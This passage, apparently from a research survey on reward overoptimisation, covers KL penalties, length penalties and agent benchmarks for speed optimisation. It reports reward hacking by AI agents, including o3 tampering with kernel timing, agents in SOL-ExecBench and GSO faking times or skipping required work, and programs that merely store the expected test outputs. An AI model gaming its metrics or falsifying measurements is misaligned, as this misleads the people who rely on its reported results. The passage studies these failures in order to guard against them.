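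This happens because the comparisons don't determine how much probability unrated answers receive. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. One person preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody rated C. DPO fits this data perfectly if it gives A and B equal probability, whether that is 50 percent each or 10 percent each with the other 80 percent going to C. Real preference data covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many unrated answers could gain probability in this way.

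Larger models overoptimised less in these experiments, which may be compatible with the earlier result on agent size despite the apparent conflict. In DPO the language model also acts as the reward model, so a larger language model is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models helped in the gold-standard experiment.

### What a KL penalty can and can't do

In the gold-standard experiment, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Lambert says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation even at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on the training settings, so the question remains unsettled.

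A limit on KL divergence that is safe for one method also may not suit another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it reached a higher peak. A company that applied the best limit for best-of-n to reinforcement learning would stop training much too soon.

KL divergence measures how unusual the new behaviour would have been for the original model, not how harmful it is. Suppose the original support agent wrote a reply of 60 tokens or fewer one time in ten. A new policy that always picks from those short replies has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3, about the same as best-of-26, which is a fairly mild amount of optimisation. So a penalty loose enough to allow useful improvement could also allow an agent that never writes a full answer.

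In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that under some conditions the KL penalty gives no protection. They treat the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error, and ask how common huge errors are. Suppose a flaw in the reward model makes one answer in a million score over 1,000 points too high. A policy that gives such answers 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If one answer in a trillion scores over a million points too high, a policy that gives such answers once in every 100,000 replies gains at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015.

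Errors like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that they become rare only slowly as they get larger. With such errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence, while the typical customer gets the same answers as before. If large errors are much rarer than this and are unrelated to the true value, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the true value, provided that better answers exist.

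The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked fairly safe in this respect. The researchers scored 16,000 chatbot answers with one open reward model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Random strings of tokens gave a similar result for a second model and an ambiguous one for the first. The researchers also searched for strings that would fool the first model. Using the best of these in 1 percent of replies would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the score by less than 0.03 points. But real errors are probably related to the true value, so the reassuring half of the theory doesn't strictly apply to them.

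A simple speed reward, which gives the agent points for each second saved, can't fail in the catastrophic way because no reply can save more than the whole wait. This limits the bonus for any single reply, but the agent's answers could still get steadily shorter.

### How much optimisation the data supports

A reward model trained on more comparisons should allow more optimisation before quality falls. The gold-standard experiment confirmed this but did not yield a clean rule for how much more. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes such a rule.

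They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A comparison gives information only about the two answers in it, so M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. Using the data then amounts to picking the best of at most 2M random draws, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. This leads to a ceiling:

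gain in true score ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the share of the pool that could answer any given prompt. With p set to 1 for simplicity, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 500 times as many (300,000) allow at most 5.2σ, only 37 percent more.

Increasing K raises the ceiling only until K reaches log(1 + 2pM), so the limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data justifies adding about 0.7 to the limit, however large the dataset already is.

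To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score rose in line with √log M, which accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels were perfect and about 95 to 96 percent when they were noisy, with about a third differing from the perfect ones. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, but plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment is good evidence that extra data brings quickly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the precise formula.

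No people supplied labels in this study either, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training an agent. In their theory, if a reward model made ideal use of its data, the true score would level off when the data ran out. The falls in real experiments come from reward models that make less than ideal use of their data.

### Ways to delay the fall

One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the agent changes, so that the reward model learns about the answers the agent now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting a total training distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, the score peaks at about 1.5 in a single stage, and splitting the same distance into four stages would raise it to about 3.5. They didn't test this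 prediction, which assumes, perhaps optimistically, that α and β stay the same from stage to stage.

Another remedy is an ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models trained separately on the same task. Their scores tend to be close for familiar answers and far apart for strange ones. Suppose three models score a complete reply about a refund at 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and an odd reply at 4.8, 1.2 and 0.6. The odd reply has the higher average, 2.2 to 2.0. If the system uses the lowest score instead, the complete reply wins by 1.9 to 0.6.

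*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and colleagues, tested ensembles in the gold-standard setting. They reduced overoptimisation, though reinforcement learning still needed a small KL penalty. Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tried a single model with three separate outputs. Ordinary training again led to a fall in the gold score. The three-output model avoided much of that fall and reached gold scores similar to those of three full models, after one pass through the data instead of three.

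An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. If the people who supplied the comparisons favoured replies with apologies, all three models may learn to reward apologies, and they will agree with one another. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to stop the reward model from learning irrelevant features. Their method, which first appeared in *InfoRM* (2024), makes the reward model compress each answer into a short internal summary and score only that. Training favours summaries that predict which answer people chose and penalises any other information in them. The summaries should therefore leave out features unrelated to people's choices. But if apologies were more common in the chosen replies, they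 help to predict the choice, so the penalty does not apply to them.

The researchers trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge the answers, with each pair shown in both orders. For Llama 2 on questions about helpfulness, the new method beat a standard reward model in 58.5 percent of comparisons and lost 13.9 percent, with the rest tied. It won 49.2 percent of comparisons against an ensemble that averaged its members' scores, and lost 15.3 percent.

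The results against a standard reward model with a KL penalty were mixed. On prompts that test whether a model avoids harmful answers, the new method lost more often than it won for two of the four language models. For Qwen2.5, it won 29.7 percent of comparisons and lost 37.8 percent. Miao and colleagues then added a penalty for answers whose summaries lie far from those of the original model's answers. With this penalty, the method won 33.9 percent for Qwen2.5 and lost 27.1 percent. There was no gold score, so all of these figures depend on GPT-4's judgement.

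The summaries can also give warning of reward hacking during training. In these experiments, the share of answers with unusual summaries stayed low early on and then jumped as reward hacking set in, so a team could stop training when it sees the jump. That would be cheaper than having people grade answers throughout, but it doesn't replace human grading. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking the final system with human judgements not used in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

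In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a different approach for training that combines several rewards. Each reward has a point beyond which raising it no longer improves the result. Researchers first find these points by optimising the rewards and checking the answers against a better measure of quality. They then train the agent to reach each point and stop there. The training process does this by adjusting the weight on each reward as it goes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model, keeping KL divergence low while the reward reaches its target.

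This approach suits the support agent. The company could reward useful answers throughout training, but reward speed only until the average reply takes about ten seconds, the best response time in the worked example. To find its own target, a real company would need to know how much quality its answers lose as they get shorter.

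## Experiments that reward short answers

Many researchers have rewarded models for short answers, usually because long ones are expensive to produce. Their experiments are the closest available test of how a speed score would affect an agent, although nearly all of them count tokens instead of seconds. In their survey of these methods, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhu and Li (2025) explain that most studies leave out waiting time because it depends heavily on hardware, software and model size.

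Token counts are a good substitute for response time when a model handles one question at a time. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, timed a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training that cut its average output from 400 tokens to 115. The time per question fell almost in proportion, from 3.1 seconds to 0.97. When the system worked on all the questions in parallel, the time per question only halved.

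Most of these experiments use maths problems. The grader checks only the final number, which makes accuracy easy to measure. But a model that gets the number right loses no marks for leaving out the explanation, and a support agent's customers often need one.

### A fixed price per token

The simplest way to reward short answers is to charge the model for every token:

reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens

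Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the penalty per token. Suppose λ is 0.005 and the support agent has two possible answers to a question about a refund. The right answer takes 250 tokens, so it scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. The wrong answer takes 30 tokens, so it scores 0 − 0.15 = −0.15. A wrong answer scores higher than any right answer that is more than 1/λ tokens longer, or 200 tokens in this example.

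In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, with this reward and this λ. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The table shows their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The last column applies the reward formula to their figures.

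| Training steps | Accuracy | Average length | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 tokens | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 tokens | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 tokens | 0.209 |

The reward rose throughout while the model got worse at maths. A wrong answer has to be 200 tokens shorter than a right one to score higher, and most answers were too short for a gap that large. But the model can still raise its average reward by making every answer a little shorter, even if it gets a few more questions wrong. At this λ, saving two tokens per answer makes up for losing one percentage point of accuracy. The model saved 49 tokens per answer, which added 0.245 to its average reward, and lost 18.3 points of accuracy, which took away 0.183. A length penalty that looks safe when we compare two answers can therefore still be too high for training.

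Accuracy also fell on three other sets of problems. On MultiArith, which is easy, it fell from 97.8 to 83.9 percent, and the average reward fell slightly during training, from 0.77 to 0.75. The model had shortened those answers too much even by the measure it was trained on. It had probably learned to be brief in general instead of judging how much working each question needed.

Hard questions may encourage this habit. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, their scores differ only because of length, so the shortest score best and the model learns only to write less. A small λ doesn't help much, because GRPO normally divides the scores by their spread within the group, which magnifies small differences.

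This is strong evidence that a length penalty can ruin a model quickly, but it covers only one small model and one value of λ. Xie and colleagues ran the penalty as a baseline for their own method to beat, so they had little reason to look for a milder one that worked.

### Short answers without a speed reward

An agent's answers can get shorter even if nobody rewards speed. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts break the company's rules. The models explained their reasoning and then gave a label, and in one setup the reward depended only on whether the label was right. In a typical run, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some responses had no substantive explanation before the label, "True" or "False".

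The reward gave no points for a good explanation, so the model could leave it out without lowering its score. If a company's support agent has become curt, the cause could therefore be a reward that only checks whether the agent chose the right action, such as approving or refusing a refund, rather than the agent's speed score.

The short explanations also distorted the measured rate of factual errors. The rate fell during training, but Liu and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the shorter text, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong. The explanations were no better grounded in the posts or the rules. To counter this, the researchers added rewards for the length of the reasoning and for its quality, which was scored against a written rubric.

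*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a model that answers questions about sound. When only the final answer earned a reward, responses shrank almost to nothing. Response length stayed steady under the full method, which also scored the reasoning and included a length penalty. Removing the penalty but keeping the reasoning score made responses grow without limit.

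### Charging only correct answers

One obvious repair is to apply the length penalty only to correct answers, so that a short wrong answer earns nothing for being short. Xie and colleagues use this reward in their own method:

reward = correctness × (1 − 0.01 × number of tokens)

A wrong answer scores zero at any length. A right answer scores 0.75 at 25 tokens but falls below zero past 100 tokens, which makes it worse than a wrong one. This rarely mattered in the paper's main experiment, where written reasoning averaged about 26 tokens after training, but it would be a serious flaw for a support agent whose good answers need several hundred tokens.

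Their method shortened the written reasoning by 58.4 percent and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, a far smaller drop than the fixed penalty caused. But it also let the model replace parts of its reasoning with internal vectors that it never turns into words, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reward.

Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, added another safeguard. They centred the penalty, so that the adjustments within each group add up to zero. Each correct answer gets

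adjustment = −λ × (length − average length) ÷ (longest − shortest)

where all the lengths are those of correct answers to the same question. Suppose three correct answers have 40, 60 and 110 tokens, and λ is 0.1. Their average is 70 and their range is 70, so the adjustments are about +0.043, +0.014 and −0.057. If all three had been 20 tokens shorter, the adjustments would have been the same. The group's total reward can rise only if more of its answers are correct, which should remove any reason to trade accuracy for length.

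Ning and colleagues found that the model could still make this trade, probably because GRPO only compares answers within a group, so the total doesn't matter much. Training still favours shorter correct answers over longer ones, and the model may learn to give short answers even to questions that need more work.

They therefore made the adjustment depend on difficulty. If every answer in the group was correct, they treated the question as easy and favoured the shorter answers. If some were wrong, they gave a bonus to the longer correct ones. They tested this on two versions of Llama 3.2 1B that reason in internal vectors. One version used 53 percent fewer reasoning tokens and kept its accuracy, at about 50 percent. The other used 62 percent fewer, and its accuracy fell from 51.4 to 48.1 percent.

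### Penalties that depend on difficulty

The method of Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, makes the penalty grow gradually as questions get easier. Each correct answer loses

α × (1 − exp(−α × c)) × (length − average length) ÷ standard deviation of the lengths

where c is the number of correct answers in a group of eight, and α is 0.2. Again, the lengths are those of the correct answers. If all eight are correct, an answer one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.16 points. If only two are correct, it loses 0.07.

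A penalty of this kind can still discourage correct answers. Suppose seven of the eight answers are correct. The adjustments cancel out, so the group's average score is 0.875. A correct answer one standard deviation longer than average scores 0.85, which is below the group's average, so GRPO makes it less likely. Tan and colleagues correct for this by always treating right answers as better than average. They also give less weight to whatever the model writes after first reaching the right answer, since much of that is repeated checking.

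The combined method shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by almost 40 percent and raised its accuracy by nearly two points from before training. But training on correctness alone also improves accuracy, so it provides a fairer comparison. The combined method beat correctness-only training by 2.4 points on AMC23 and 1 point on MATH500, the two easier test sets of the four. It did worse on the harder AIME competition problems, by 2.3 points on the 2024 set and 2.8 on the 2025 set. Tan and colleagues suggest that shortening the answers so aggressively may have removed steps that hard problems need.

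*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) proposes checking whether longer answers are more accurate for each question. The method sorts a group of answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. If one of the four shorter answers is correct and three of the four longer ones are, the reward favours longer answers to that question. If the shorter half does better, the reward favours shorter answers, and if there is no difference, it ignores length. The method repeats this check throughout training, so the reward could stop favouring short answers once brevity starts to reduce accuracy. With so few answers per question, though, chance will often decide which half looks better.

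All of these methods need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Such a check exists for maths problems but often not for a support agent's replies, and a company that could check those replies reliably would have less reason to score its agent on speed.

### How far answers can shrink without loss

*Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can write less and stay accurate. It first studies ordinary length penalties, using two designs and three values of λ, the penalty's weight. A larger λ shortened answers faster but reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. Accuracy therefore depends on the strength of the penalty as well as the final length of the answers.

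They also tracked whether the shorter answers to each question were more often correct. At first they were, which suggests that there was padding to remove. This advantage faded as training went on, much as the benefit of shorter replies runs out in the worked example with customers.

Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest that a model is overthinking if its shorter answers are more often right, and thinking too little if its longer ones are. This test probably isn't a reliable guide to when to stop, because in their runs accuracy was already falling while the advantage of short answers was still shrinking. An answer may be long because the model got stuck, and making it write less won't help it solve the problem. This is another example of the causal version of Goodhart's law, since a short answer is a sign of success but doesn't cause it.

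Their own method has no length penalty. In each group it finds the shortest correct answer and gives the model an extra push towards it. If no answer is correct, there is no push. They tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on seven sets of maths problems:

| Training | Qwen3-8B: tokens | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9,250 | 68.9% | 8,809 | 68.4% |
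| Correctness only | 5,998 | 70.6% | 5,689 | 69.5% |
| Push towards shortest correct answer | 5,133 | 71.7% | 4,716 | 71.3% |
| Penalty with fixed length limits | 4,311 | 67.6% | 4,712 | 66.3% |
| Penalty relative to the group | 3,967 | 64.4% | 2,993 | 60.3% |

The results for the smaller model are the most informative because two methods reached almost the same answer length, about 4,700 tokens. The model that learned from its shortest correct answers was five points more accurate than the one trained with a fixed penalty. So answers of similar length can differ in accuracy depending on how training shortened them.

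Most of the reduction came from training on correctness alone, which cut the larger model's answers by 35 percent and made it slightly more accurate. The new method cut them by a further 14 percent. These models started with a lot of padding, so the results don't show that an agent with fairly short answers could shorten them without losing accuracy.

How much a penalty reduced accuracy also depended on the question. On GSM8K, the group-relative penalty shortened the larger model's answers by 71 percent, and accuracy fell by less than one point. On the 2025 AIME problems, it shortened them by 52 percent, and accuracy fell by almost ten points. If most of a company's support questions are easy, its average quality score could look fine while customers with difficult problems get much worse answers.

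*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that applying the same penalty to every reasoning step sharply reduced accuracy on AIME. A method that divided the penalty unevenly among the steps reduced the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens and kept average accuracy at 53.4 percent.

### Tasks with a one-word answer

In one experiment, accuracy was higher with a length penalty than without it. Gurung and colleagues trained a model to read short stories and say whether each contains a plot hole. Half a point was the most that the model could lose for length:

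reward = correctness − 0.5 × (length ÷ maximum length)

A right answer that stays within the maximum scores at least 0.5, and a wrong one can't score above zero, so a short wrong answer never beats a long right one. (An answer that the limit cuts off scores zero.)

With the penalty, the trained model's accuracy rose from 88.7 to 91.9 percent, while its average token use fell from 115 to 17. When Gurung and colleagues combined the penalty with their own method, which replaces some written reasoning with internal vectors, accuracy reached 93.5 percent with 6 tokens.

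The rise in accuracy from 88.7 to 91.9 percent may be due to chance, since the test set had only about 62 stories and the difference amounts to two more correct answers. Even so, the penalty cut the output by 85 percent with no sign of harm.

The task suits short answers unusually well because the user only wants a yes or a no. Gurung and colleagues expected a length penalty to be harder to balance in their other task, planning the next chapter of a book. A support agent gets both kinds of request. It can answer "Has my order shipped?" with one word and perhaps a date, but it may need several paragraphs to help a customer return a faulty present without a receipt. A plain speed score puts the same pressure on both replies.

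### Telling a model to be brief

Other experiments instruct a model to be concise instead of training it to be. They test whether short answers are worse, but can't show whether a speed reward would make answers short. Commercial products use such instructions too. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, includes 25-word and 100-word limits in its instructions.

The best-known test comes from Giskard, a French company that checks AI models for faults. Its *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* introduces the Phare benchmark, which the company used to measure how often models give false information. Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the models less reliable. DIGIT quotes the company's researchers as saying that "hallucination resistance", the ability to avoid false information, dropped by as much as 20 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell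 20 percentage points, from 84 to 64 percent, and GPT-4o's fell 11 points, from 74 to 63 percent.

ITdaily's *Short answers increase risk of AI hallucinations* reports Giskard's explanation that correcting a mistake takes space. Suppose a customer asks how to use a company's 90-day refund guarantee, but the company only offers 30 days. "Go to Orders and click Refund" is short and seems helpful, but it leaves the customer believing the guarantee lasts 90 days. A good reply has to explain the real limit before telling the customer what to do.

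Other language models graded the answers, and such graders tend to prefer longer ones, so they might have marked the concise answers down unfairly. *Phare* (2025) checked for this by reviewing 50 grades for answers written under a conciseness instruction and 50 for answers written without one, and found three mistakes in each group. Grader bias is therefore unlikely to explain a 20-point drop. But with samples this small, the graders' error rates could still differ by several points, so the smaller drops in the benchmark are less certain.

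The finding may also be out of date, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are old models and newer ones may be better at correcting a false assumption in one sentence. Giskard still maintains the benchmark, but there seem to be no published results on concise answers from 2026 models.

### Rewards that favour long answers

Reward models often have the opposite bias and encourage padding, as in the earlier example of causal Goodhart.

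In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained models on maths and science questions, which have checkable answers, and on general conversation, where a reward model scored each reply from −5 to 5. On the conversations, the replies got longer and longer, but the reasoning before them didn't improve.

Zeng and colleagues added a penalty for long replies to general requests:

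- Replies of up to 1,024 tokens lose nothing.
- Replies between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens lose 0.0005 points per token, counting the whole reply.
- Longer replies lose 2 points.

A 2,000-token reply therefore loses 1 point. Cutting it to 1,000 tokens restores that point, but cutting it further, to 60 tokens, adds nothing. The fixed penalty per token has no such threshold, so it always favours shorter replies. If a company wants to use length in an agent's reward, a threshold like this one is much safer, provided it's high enough for the longest answers customers need.

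A second penalty applies when the reply is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning before it. It is meant to make the model think more before writing a long answer. But a model could avoid the penalty by padding its hidden reasoning, which would make the customer wait longer. With both penalties, response length grew more steadily during training.

Because of this bias, a small length penalty can improve an agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives 0.002 points too many for every extra token. A penalty of 0.002 per token cancels the error, so the agent gains only from tokens that improve the answer. A penalty of 0.001 leaves some padding. With a penalty of 0.005, the agent loses a net 0.003 points for each extra token, so it starts to drop explanations that are worth less than that per token.

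Nobody knows the size of the bias in advance, and it may differ between a question about opening hours and one about a damaged parcel. A company could estimate it by having people write a short and a long version of each reply, with the same information in both, and measuring how much higher the reward model scores the long versions. It would have to repeat the test whenever it retrained the reward model.

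## Experiments with agents told to improve one number

The experiments on short answers changed how a model writes by training it. Researchers can also take an agent that is already trained, give it a number to improve and see what it does. Most of these tests ask the agent to make a program run faster. The agent can write and run code, so it has more ways to raise its score than a model that only answers questions.

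An agent can cheat on a speed test by doing less of the task, as the support agent does when it leaves out the refund instructions. The program then runs faster but no longer does everything it should. The agent can also falsify the measurement so that the recorded time is shorter than the real one, which is called reward tampering.

Keeping the timer out of the agent's reach prevents false times but doesn't stop the agent from skipping work, so a company needs a separate defence against that. Skipped work is probably the greater danger with support agents, because they rarely need access to the log that records their response times.

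### False times

The best-known case of false timing involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In one of its tests of early versions of o3, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had the model speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. OpenAI's system card for o3 reports that the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. In at least some of these, it altered the timing to make the program appear far faster than it was.

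OpenAI reports that o3 tried some form of reward hacking in roughly 1 percent of attempts across all of METR's tasks, while The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives 1 to 2 percent. The rate on the kernel task was 21 percent, but that comes from only 24 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 42 percent. A low average over many tasks can therefore include a high rate on the few where cheating is easy.

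Newer models have replaced o3, but false timing hasn't gone away. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for writing fast kernels, used automatic checks to look for cheating in everything the agents submitted. It flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent. These were the most common types:

| What the agent did | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculated less precisely than the task required | 6.4% |
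| Altered the recorded time | 3.3% |
| Kept some of the work hidden from the timer | 2.5% |
| Reused earlier results during the timed run | 1.6% |

Imprecise calculation and reused results, which are both ways of doing less work, together make up 8 percent of submissions, compared with 5.8 percent for false times. So even where agents could interfere with the timer, they more often did less work. The figures exclude any cheating that the checks missed.

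### Doing less of the task

Calculating less precisely means, for example, keeping about three significant digits of each number instead of seven. The chip finishes faster, and the result may still be close enough to pass the test. Engineers often choose to do this, and it counts as cheating here only because the task asked for full precision.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for making software faster, draws this boundary case by case. If a company always runs a program on the same kind of data, tuning the program to that data is good engineering. But one agent worked out how the benchmark checked its program and then changed the code to suit those checks. For an improvement to count as real, most of the gain should remain when equivalent data replaces the test data.

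The same criterion applies to a support agent. Suppose a company tests its agent on 200 questions that mostly need one-line answers, and the agent becomes very brief. If customers ask similar questions, the agent has adapted well. If half of the customers need help with a complicated return, much of the measured improvement comes from the choice of test questions.

Correctness tests catch only some of the skipped work. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them*, a post about the GSO benchmark for speeding up software, reports that on average 30 percent of a model's solutions were reward hacks. Some hacks deleted features to make the program look faster. Hacks that passed the tests made up 18 percent of all solutions, so the tests caught only about two fifths of the hacks.

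Requiring a larger speedup also filtered out many hacks, because crude tricks didn't make the programs fast enough. This wouldn't work for response time, because no honest answer can be faster than an empty one. A stricter target would favour the agent that skips the most work.

Agents may also skip work even when they understand what the user wants. In a one-week course project, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer asked o3 to speed up a script that trains a model, while keeping the trained model almost the same. The obvious shortcut is to skip the training and hand in a copy of the finished model. Another language model classed all ten runs as cheating.

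Telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the model made no difference, and neither did clearer instructions or rewording the task as a casual request from a colleague. When the engineer warned o3 that cheating would lead to disqualification, the judge classed only three of ten runs as cheating. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one old model on one task, and the engineer had checked the judge on only a few examples.

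### Making a language model faster under a quality check

*InferenceBench* (2026) is the closest of these tests to the running example, because the agent's job is to make a language model respond faster. Each agent gets two hours, one graphics chip and a small open model, Mistral-7B. The agent can change almost anything about the software that runs the model, but it is told not to do certain things, such as pass the work to an outside service, replace the model or tamper with the evaluation.

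The benchmark also includes a guardrail metric, which requires the faster system to keep at least 95 percent of the original's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. If the original answered 200 correctly, for example, the new one would need at least 190. Another AI agent also checks each run for cheating.

The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and agent software, for a total of 180 runs:

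| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 117 | 65.0% |
| Failed or didn't complete the quality check | 34 | 18.9% |
| Flagged for cheating | 11 | 6.1% |
| Left a server that didn't work | 18 | 10.0% |

Human reviewers checked 50 of the runs and found no runs wrongly flagged as violations and one missed violation, so the figure of 6.1 percent is probably about right. The quality failures are harder to interpret because the totals don't separate agents that may have traded accuracy for speed from agents that may have broken something by accident.

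The best agent made the model about 8 times faster than a basic setup. An ordinary search program, which tried different settings for the same two hours, made it 11.5 times faster, so the agents missed much of the legitimate improvement available. In a typical run, the agent tried only one set of non-default settings and spent the rest of its time measuring again, fixing problems or making small adjustments. These agents were much weaker optimisers than the ones in the theory, which keep going until the score is close to its maximum.

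The low cheating rate doesn't show that an agent scored on response time would keep its answers complete. Two of the benchmark's four tasks score time to first token and time per token, and shorter answers improve neither. The quality check tests whether a model can pick the right option out of ten, but a model that does this well can still be bad at explaining how to return a parcel. A company using this design would need a guardrail that grades whole replies.

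### Gains that disappear outside the test

A program can pass every check and still be useless in practice. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, include an earlier study of this problem as an appendix to *SpecBench*. They gave three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) 43 kernels to improve, along with 10 algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing.

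The agent made 100 rounds of edits and received a score after each. For a kernel, the score was its speed when run alone. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a complete model and measured how fast the whole program ran. For an algorithm, the score came from a few test cases, and the researchers kept a larger set hidden. They counted an optimisation as a hack if it raised the visible score without raising the hidden one, or if a kernel failed in the complete program.

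By this count, 73.8 percent of the kernel optimisations and 46.8 percent of the algorithm optimisations were hacks. In some of these runs, the agent reviewed its own work for cheating. In the runs without this review, the rates were 78.5 and 44.1 percent.

The percentages probably overstate how often the agents cheated, because an honest improvement can count as a hack. If an agent doubles the speed of a kernel that takes up 2 percent of the training time, the whole program gets only 1 percent faster, and ordinary timing variation could hide that. For the algorithms, a hack may just be overfitting to the visible cases. It is safer to read the figures as how often a visible gain brought no measurable benefit, which a company would want to know even if no agent had cheated.

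The problem got worse as the agents kept working. After 10 rounds, the share of kernel tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain. After 100 rounds, the difference was 57.8 points. Zhao and colleagues think most of the real improvement came early and later rounds increasingly favoured edits that raised only the visible score. The reward model experiments showed a similar pattern.

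Asking the agent to review its own work didn't reliably help. The researchers showed it the history of its edits at random points and asked whether it was exploiting the test. On the kernels, a 15 percent chance of review after each round cut the hacking rate from 78.5 to 61.5 percent. But with a 10 or 20 percent chance, the rate was about 80 percent. The improvement may be luck, since no obvious reason explains why only the middle setting would work. Reviewing after every new best score lowered the rate to 59.1 percent on the kernels but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on the algorithms.

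### When the visible tests check one thing at a time

In SpecBench, the number to improve is the share of visible tests that a program passes, not speed. The 30 tasks range from a small tool that reads data files to a complete operating system. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden ones check features in combination. For a support agent, comparable visible tests might check order lookup and refunds separately, and a hidden test might involve a customer who wants a refund for one item out of three.

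Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks with under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the code. Length is only a rough guide to the size of the gap, though, because it explained only about a fifth of the variation.

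In one run, the task was to build a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run. The agent wrote a compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It also wrote a program that only stored the right outputs for the visible tests, and this passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the second program because it had the higher visible score. A team that always keeps the faster version of its support agent could similarly discard a slower version that is much better.

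Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature without connecting it to the others. This still counts as reward hacking, but the agent may not have been trying to cheat.

Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points on one database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed it on several others. Such tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but has had no reason to, and may not help when the work is too hard.

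Human supervision doesn't necessarily fill the gaps in a test either. Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted a faulty program that it should have rejected. The tests its developers used had covered only valid programs.

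### Choosing agents by a score they can't see

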